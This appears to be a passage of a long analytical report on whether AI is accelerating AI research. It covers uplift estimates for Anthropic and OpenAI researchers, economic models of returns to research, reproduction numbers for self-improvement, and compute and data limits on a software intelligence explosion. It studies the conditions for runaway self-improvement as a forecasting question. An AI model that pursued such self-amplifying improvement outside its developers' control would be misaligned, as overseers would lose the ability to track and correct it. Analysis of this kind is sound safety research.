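The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, where *M* is the rise in code output. This expression is zero when *M* equals e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. The model also rules out fixed proportions, because at σ = 0 code output could at most have doubled before other work limited it.

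The result is more sensitive to how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa uses one half, a rough median of what people he asked found reasonable. With one third, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2, the cube root of 8, and a smaller share lowers it further. If AI also made the non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

These calculations count a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024. If AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

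The quality of the code matters as well as its length. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers of open-source projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic's engineers do review and accept the code counted in the eightfold figure, so halving that figure would be too harsh. A more serious objection is that they may be merging a lot of code that works but contributes little to research, because it is quick or fun to make. Kwa takes this objection seriously and still settles on about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time now and how they divided it before AI.

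### OpenAI's agents and its self-improvement index

The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs models for internal coding rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, according to the company's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not publish the level it reached, which could be a small part of its research compute or most of it. The figure measures an input, as the company acknowledges, and a team could use 100 times as much AI without learning 100 times as much.

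OpenAI also reported an "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement, which combines tests based on real research tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Its score on writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, rose from 29% to 61%. On a test built around NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, its score rose from 3% to only 10%. The index measures how well a model does set tasks, not how much faster OpenAI's researchers work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

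OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That month, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Compute had also grown, so researchers might have been able to run more experiments even without better agents.

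The agents also took up some of the time they saved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output went into high-level planning, which involves the research taste that people still supply. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research but expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

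### From researcher uplift to the pace of AI progress

Even if people agreed on a figure for uplift, they could still disagree about its effect. With compute fixed, Redwood Research's formula converts its own guess of 1.55 into AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, Kwa's figure of 2.5 into 1.4 times, and the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll into 1.75 times. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI as a sign of dramatic acceleration, and said in the system card that Mythos Preview was well short of causing one.

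Redwood Research calculates that reaching that doubling would take an uplift of about 5.3, and it estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8. Anthropic's system card gives roughly ten times the uplift that the company observed, which would be about 40. One percent more uplift speeds up AI progress by about 0.4 percent on Redwood's estimate and 0.2 percent on Anthropic's. Anthropic has not published the model behind its figure. Redwood Research thinks 40 is far too high if it refers to how much faster researchers actually work, and suspects that Anthropic may instead have meant the speedup that staff would report in a survey.

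In Cunningham and colleagues' model, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research and development at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI raises their productivity, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, with signs that it has been rising. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a 9% gain per point compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity, compared with more than ninefold at 15%. If engineers overestimate the effect of AI on their work, as the developers did in 2025, the true gain per point is further below the 15% threshold.

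## When each improvement makes the next easier or harder to find

The 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much harder AI research becomes as it advances. Economists have measured this effect in other fields.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. In every case studied, effort was rising while results per researcher were falling. The main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. By 2020, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A 2017 summary of the same work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, also mentions medicine and crop yields.

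A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the word "harder", because using it assumes that steady exponential growth is normal. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, increasing more than 30 million-fold. A recent doubling therefore added far more density than an early one, so it is not obvious that both should have taken the same number of people.

Both descriptions fit the same history. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled 25 times. If chips could have done the research themselves, and their contribution had grown in proportion to their density, research effort would have grown far faster than those gains required. Unlike those chips, AI systems now do part of the research that improves them.

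### Jones's model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed a model in which progress depends on research effort and on how much researchers have already found. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is research effort, then

dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−h),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *h* describes how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

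growth rate = k · E^λ / A^h.

Suppose that λ = 1 and *h* = 0.5. If effort stays the same while efficiency rises fourfold, the growth rate halves. To keep the growth rate steady, effort must double for every two doublings of efficiency.

This ratio, λ/*h*, is called the returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time *cumulative* research effort doubles. When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

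### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. If running an AI researcher takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−h). The growth rate rises with efficiency if λ is greater than *h*, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

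The simplest case has no penalty for parallel work, so λ = 1. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much work as the last one. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and therefore 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, these small differences add up as follows:

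| Returns to research (*r*) | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling | All 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 0.7 months | 4 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 161 months | 82 years |

Twenty doublings make efficiency about a million times higher. At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. The first six take 27.5 months and each later group of six takes half as long as the one before, so the sum 27.5 + 13.75 + 6.9 + … never exceeds 55. At *r* = 0.8, the total time has no limit, and progress keeps slowing but never stops.

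A penalty for parallel work greatly changes how quickly progress accelerates, but not whether it does. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, multiplies the length of each doubling by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next. *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. Their median guess for *p* is 0.3, partly because fixed compute limits the number of experiments. Doubling the researchers then speeds up progress by only 23%. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes nearly 15 years, compared with 55 months without the penalty.

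Any algorithm can do only so much on a fixed set of chips, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling until software reaches this limit. They place the limit 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They base this range largely on guesses about how efficiently humans learn and how far AI could surpass them.

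A ceiling 36 doublings away is near the middle of that range. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after six doublings. Without a penalty for parallel work, the doubling time shrinks from six months to about four and then grows again, and the fourteenth doubling takes longer than the first. AI would still become 64 times as efficient during the period of acceleration.

### Estimates of *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of *r* in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most of them come from *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared improvements in software with the growth of research effort in five areas:

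| Area of software | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The interval for chess follows from its standard error of 0.15. Chess has the best data and is the only area with a central estimate below 1. Four of the five intervals include 1, so these data can't show whether progress in those areas would speed up or slow down.

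Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it is more relevant to today's leading AI systems. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which implies an *r* of 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". Later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

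None of these numbers directly describes AI that improves itself on fixed compute. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because better software also makes AI more capable, and because improvements made after a model's main training run add to the gains. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute every year. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and make the adjustments one by one:

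| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new, easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its ceiling by 2030 | 1.2 |

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure of 1.2. Several adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and most involve a good deal of judgement. For example, the adjustment for more capable models doubles *r*. Without it, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow.

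The historical data have other weaknesses. The estimate for computer vision measures effort by the number of researchers, although their average skill may have changed. It also measures the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to *run* one. Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing one growth rate by another can overstate *r*, and probably did so substantially for chess. If part of an improvement came from faster computers, for example, this method would count that part as the researchers' work.

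AI may also exhaust its good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. METR interviewed contributors to the project and estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one task. If the pattern is general, estimates of *r* from human research are too high for AI research.

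### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Using a single value of *r* assumes that enough copies of any AI could do the research. By the same logic, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could replace any leading researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, avoids this assumption by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

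In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research eventually has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to do them all with the same compute.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His main source measures the cost of running models, the relevant cost here, but it covers few models and a short period, so he combines it with three estimates based on training.

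For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The estimated returns for capability are 3.45, well above the required 1, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. However, this estimate depends on METR's tasks having the same mix of lengths as real AI research.

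Tadepalli then varied all the inputs across the ranges in the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He does not treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency at the leading companies would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better data on any other input. The model leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could prevent acceleration even if both conditions held.

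### How the 15% threshold arises

People still do part of the research at AI companies, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that doesn't require full automation. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

r × (research gained per point) × (points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and all growth is measured on a natural logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, as have research staff and the compute for experiments. A one-unit increase in log efficiency adds 6.5 points, so each point must add at least 1/6.5 = 0.154, or about 15%, to research productivity.

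When *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. Each doubling also adds 4.5 points, so the pace stays steady only if those 4.5 points double the amount of research. That requires a gain of 0.154 per point.

The estimate of about 9% comes from spreading the reported fourfold uplift over the 16 points up to Claude Opus 4.8, or ln(4)/16 = 0.087. It assumes AI gave no uplift at the start. The loop's overall strength is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Doubling efficiency would raise research by only 48%. With no penalty for parallel work and no growth in staff or compute, the next doubling would take about 35% longer than the last.

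Several of the inputs are uncertain enough to change this result:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|
| Original calibration | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2.5, Kwa's estimate | 0.37 |
| Uplift of 1.55, Redwood Research's guess | 0.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| The whole fourfold uplift came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |

Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. Total research also rises by less than the uplift of researchers. Both points suggest a weaker loop. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so 16 points may not be the right distance.

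Other uncertainties could make the loop stronger. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the main training run. A newer estimate that covers all stages of development is tenfold. If research inputs still grew threefold, the tenfold figure would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. But *r* would be lower than that if research inputs have grown faster than threefold lately, which they may have, since OpenAI and others now use much more compute to run coding agents.

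The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Early coding tools may have added little per point and recent ones much more, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In the last row of the table, the most recent points each add 17%, which is above the threshold.

Finally, the 6.5-point figure comes from the effect of larger training runs. It applies to better algorithms only if they raise capability in the same way as extra compute. Some past improvements have worked much better in large training runs than in small ones, so they might yield less if compute stopped growing.

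The calibration dates from 15 September 2026, so it does not include the evidence that appeared in November. Chan and colleagues, also writing in September, conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' work, so their conclusion isn't independent confirmation.

### The reproduction number

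Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = χ · a / h.

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. As in Jones's model, *h* (Burtsev's σ) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 4% harder. The reproduction number is then 5/4, or 1.25. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

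In the worked example above, where AI does all the research and every gain feeds fully into further research, the reproduction number equals *r*. The 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is also roughly a reproduction number, although they measure capability differently.

The reproduction number is separate from the speed of progress. If a company doubles its research budget, it may make improvements twice as fast, but it also reaches the harder problems twice as fast, so in Burtsev's basic model the budget cancels out of the reproduction number. A company with a reproduction number of 0.5 can progress very rapidly by adding staff and chips, while one at 1.1 may look ordinary for years because each cycle adds only a little more than the last. A steep rise in benchmark scores therefore does not establish that there is a self-amplifying loop, and the absence of a steep rise does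 not rule one out.

The pace also depends on how long an improvement takes to reach the next system. However much a company spends, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 1.25², or about 1.56-fold, a year. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

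A loop can speed up progress considerably even if it never amplifies itself. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number stays below 1, but AI still reaches broad human-like competence after 21 years instead of 24, and a much higher level after 74 years instead of 96. These times only illustrate how the model works, because nobody has yet measured *a*, χ or *h* directly. In scenarios with a stronger loop, the reproduction number rises above 1 for a while, then falls back as AI approaches the limits of its current methods. A new method could raise those limits and start another period of amplification.

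Companies also learn from each other, so a group of them can have a reproduction number above 1 even when no single member does. Suppose that each unit of improvement at one company leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at a rival, and that the rival's improvements have the same effects in return. Each unit then produces 1.1 units in total, so improvements grow across the two companies. Measuring either company alone would give a reproduction number of 0.7, which is too low to sustain that growth.

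## Limits set by computing power, data and slow experiments

Most estimates of *r* come from periods when researchers had more compute every year. If AI supplied far more labour while the number of chips stayed the same, the speed of experiments might limit the pace of research.

### Substitutes and complements

AI research uses both labour, meaning the thinking that people and AI systems do, and compute for experiments. The two are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

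Economists often use a formula in which σ stays constant however much the inputs change. With labour *L*, experiment compute *K* and equal weights, research effort is

E = [½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, the square root of *K* times the square root of *L*. Suppose that all three quantities start at 1 and compute never changes. Research effort then grows with labour as follows:

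| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the amount of research. Progress would then slow again as the remaining problems got harder.

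If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed compute requires *r* to exceed 1, as before. If σ equals 1, *r* times the weight of labour must exceed 1, so *r* must exceed 2 when labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires research to get easier as it advances, and human researchers could then produce one without AI.

### What companies' spending implies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. The method assumes that companies keep costs down. If staff become twice as expensive relative to compute, σ is 1 for a company that responds by doubling its compute per employee and 0 for one that keeps the same mix.

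Two ways of measuring compute lead to opposite conclusions. The first counts raw computing power. By this measure, compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

The second estimate is based on how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs companies could run with their compute. Training runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace these experiments with labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements.

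Whitfill and Wu can't decide between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, the estimate should have stayed the same when they added the size of training runs to the calculation. Instead, it changed completely. The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowers its σ to 0.89, just low enough to make the inputs complements.

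The data are weak too. The sample has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their two estimates of σ would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The risk is greater for the second version, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data.

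### Replies to the compute objection

Critics of the explosion argument have also borrowed figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, AI software could improve at most five or six times as fast as it does now. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that estimates from across the economy imply maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times today's, and he thinks most of them are too low for AI.

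One of Davidson's reasons is that the manufacturing data cover only about a twofold range in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise labour by several powers of ten. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers he cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. σ also tends to be higher over long periods, because firms have time to find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

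He also argues that experiments can get smaller. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the outcome depends on *r* again.

This reply fails if useful experiments must stay close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms make the experiment and the full run more powerful by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run doesn't change. Davidson answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. Algorithmic progress did not slow, though it would have if those experiments were essential.

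The record cannot show what would happen on a fixed set of chips, because total research compute and the number of researchers both rose enormously in those years. Some of the progress may also have come from larger training runs.

AI could also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding. An AI "researcher" decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, so on such tasks, replacing the expert with the AI helps about as much as having 2.3 times the compute. However, experiments this small can't show whether the same choices would work in a frontier training run, or how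 much better experiment selection can get.

The AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected similar gains from abundant AI labour, for example from removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising experiments early. They guessed, with high uncertainty, that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. Much of the researchers' range is below his, and neither they nor Davidson have measured the maximum.

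A comment on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note describes another possibility. Adding compute might always speed up research, while adding labour eventually stops helping, however much compute there is. This could happen if nobody can improve the design of an experiment beyond a certain point, and many small experiments are always worth less than a few large ones.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects compute to matter little in the early stages and perhaps a great deal later. In the table above, lowering σ from 1 to 0.8 reduces the amount of research by less than half with 100 times the labour, but by almost 99% with a million times the labour.

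### Algorithms that need large training runs

A shortage of compute can also limit progress by making good algorithms less useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for other innovations, such as better datasets, raised the total to about 76, but the earlier estimate was still nearly 300 times as large.

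The size of the training run explained most of the gap. After 2017 the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

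The extrapolation is long, because the largest models tested had only 29 million parameters. The exact multiples depend heavily on how well the LSTM would have scaled, which few people have studied. The work stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later gains from reinforcement learning may depend on scale more or less than the pretraining gains did.

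If the pattern holds, growing compute can look like a series of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. When these models are compared with an LSTM, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, even though the design doesn't change. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

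Estimates of *r* that credit such gains to research are too high for AI working on fixed compute. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r*, which he says "could very plausibly block" an explosion. His central estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, although this may count part of the effect twice, since he had already lowered the 1.2 to account for losing discoveries that larger hardware makes possible.

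Cunningham and colleagues counter that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs. Some academic groups already do this, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Scale also affects how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A small test would have shown the Transformer beating the LSTM, but by much less than it does at large scale. After such a test, researchers could reject an algorithm that does worse in small runs but better in large ones. Testing at several sizes and extrapolating the trend helps, if the trend continues.

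### Progress that comes from data

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after accounting for compute, so their estimates include gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data account for most of that improvement. His example is Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba that is far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2 even though its architecture and training setup are nearly the same. He attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets that fit the skills people test. Millidge relied mainly on his experience in the field and proposed testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

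Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With both changes together, efficiency rose about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two gains seem to overlap.

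The result may not apply to frontier models. Small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while large ones can also learn from lower-quality text. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to model recipes were valuable because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't detect. They did not study reinforcement learning, the source of much of the progress in the last two years.

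AI's reliance on data could help or hinder the feedback loop. AI systems can automate work such as filtering a dataset and measuring the result. But most of the newer datasets are selected from the same collection of web pages, and repeatedly filtering a fixed collection must eventually stop helping.

Davidson expects two further difficulties. First, AI systems would have to produce their own examples of research that surpasses the best human work. Companies now improve their data partly by paying human experts for demonstrations, but no expert could provide these. Second, AI systems would have few examples to learn from when they invented a new method, and current models need many more examples than people do. They learned about the Transformer from vast numbers of tutorials and programs as well as the original paper.

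Davidson argues that these difficulties would slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration, because they lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Steps of 6, 5 and 4 months might become 9, 7.5 and 6, and each would still be shorter than the last. He would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. His argument depends on that proportion staying about the same. If good data became harder to make with every step, the effect would be like a lower *r*, and could end the acceleration. Davidson also thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since little existing data demonstrates research taste.

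### The length of a training run

A frontier training run can take months, and adding researchers does not speed up a run that has already started. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that this delay would not stop progress from accelerating, because companies can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time.

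In a spreadsheet model from the same note, an explosion still takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Even with 30-day runs, the explosion takes more than seven months unless the other assumptions are extreme. Improvements that need no new training run, such as a better harness, can reach users sooner.

### Spurts that stall

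AI may accelerate some parts of AI development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which acceleration sustains itself for a while and then stops.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI doubles the efficiency of that process, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 75, so overall efficiency rises by a third. Further doublings reduce the total to 62.5, then about 56 and 53 units. The fourth doubling raises overall efficiency by only 6%. Even if the doublings came faster and faster, the total could never fall below 50 units.

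Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster. Testing a new architecture takes far more. GPT-5.6's scores fit this pattern, improving much more on kernels than on NanoGPT.

Agents can also run out of ideas before they run out of compute. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) describes a NanoGPT experiment in which this happened, where the spending covered both experiment compute and the cost of running the agents. More chips alone would therefore not have removed the limit, although a more capable agent might have.

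### Experiments that could measure the limits

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate needed experiments more than further modelling. They proposed measuring how much progress comes from data, testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers.

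Researchers have since carried out small versions of the first two experiments. Patel and Han separated the effects of data from those of model recipes, and Gundlach and colleagues compared algorithms across a range of sizes. Neither study came close to frontier scale, where a single test can cost as much as a commercial training run.

The third proposal, a trial that randomises both labour and compute, would measure σ most directly. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they would like AI companies to collect. It would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

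Asking managers about a doubling of labour may not reveal much, however. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5 and 1.41-fold at σ = 1. Managers could hardly tell these apart, although research effort can never exceed twice its present level at σ = 0.5 and has no limit at σ = 1. A hundredfold increase in labour would separate them clearly, raising research effort about twofold at σ = 0.5 and tenfold at σ = 1. No company can hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on the same experiment budget.

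## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speedup in its own progress. Both findings depend on the scale used to measure capability, because progress across the same models can appear to speed up on one scale and hold steady or slow down on another.

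### The same models on three scales

Suppose a company releases five models at equal intervals, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. All five are also tested on the same benchmark.

| Release | Time horizon | Doublings since the first release | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 hours | 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 16 hours | 4 | 95% |

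Progress seems to accelerate when measured in hours, because each gain is larger than the one before, but its pace is constant when measured in doublings. On the benchmark, the gains grow from 13 points to 32 and then shrink back to 13, so progress seems to stall.

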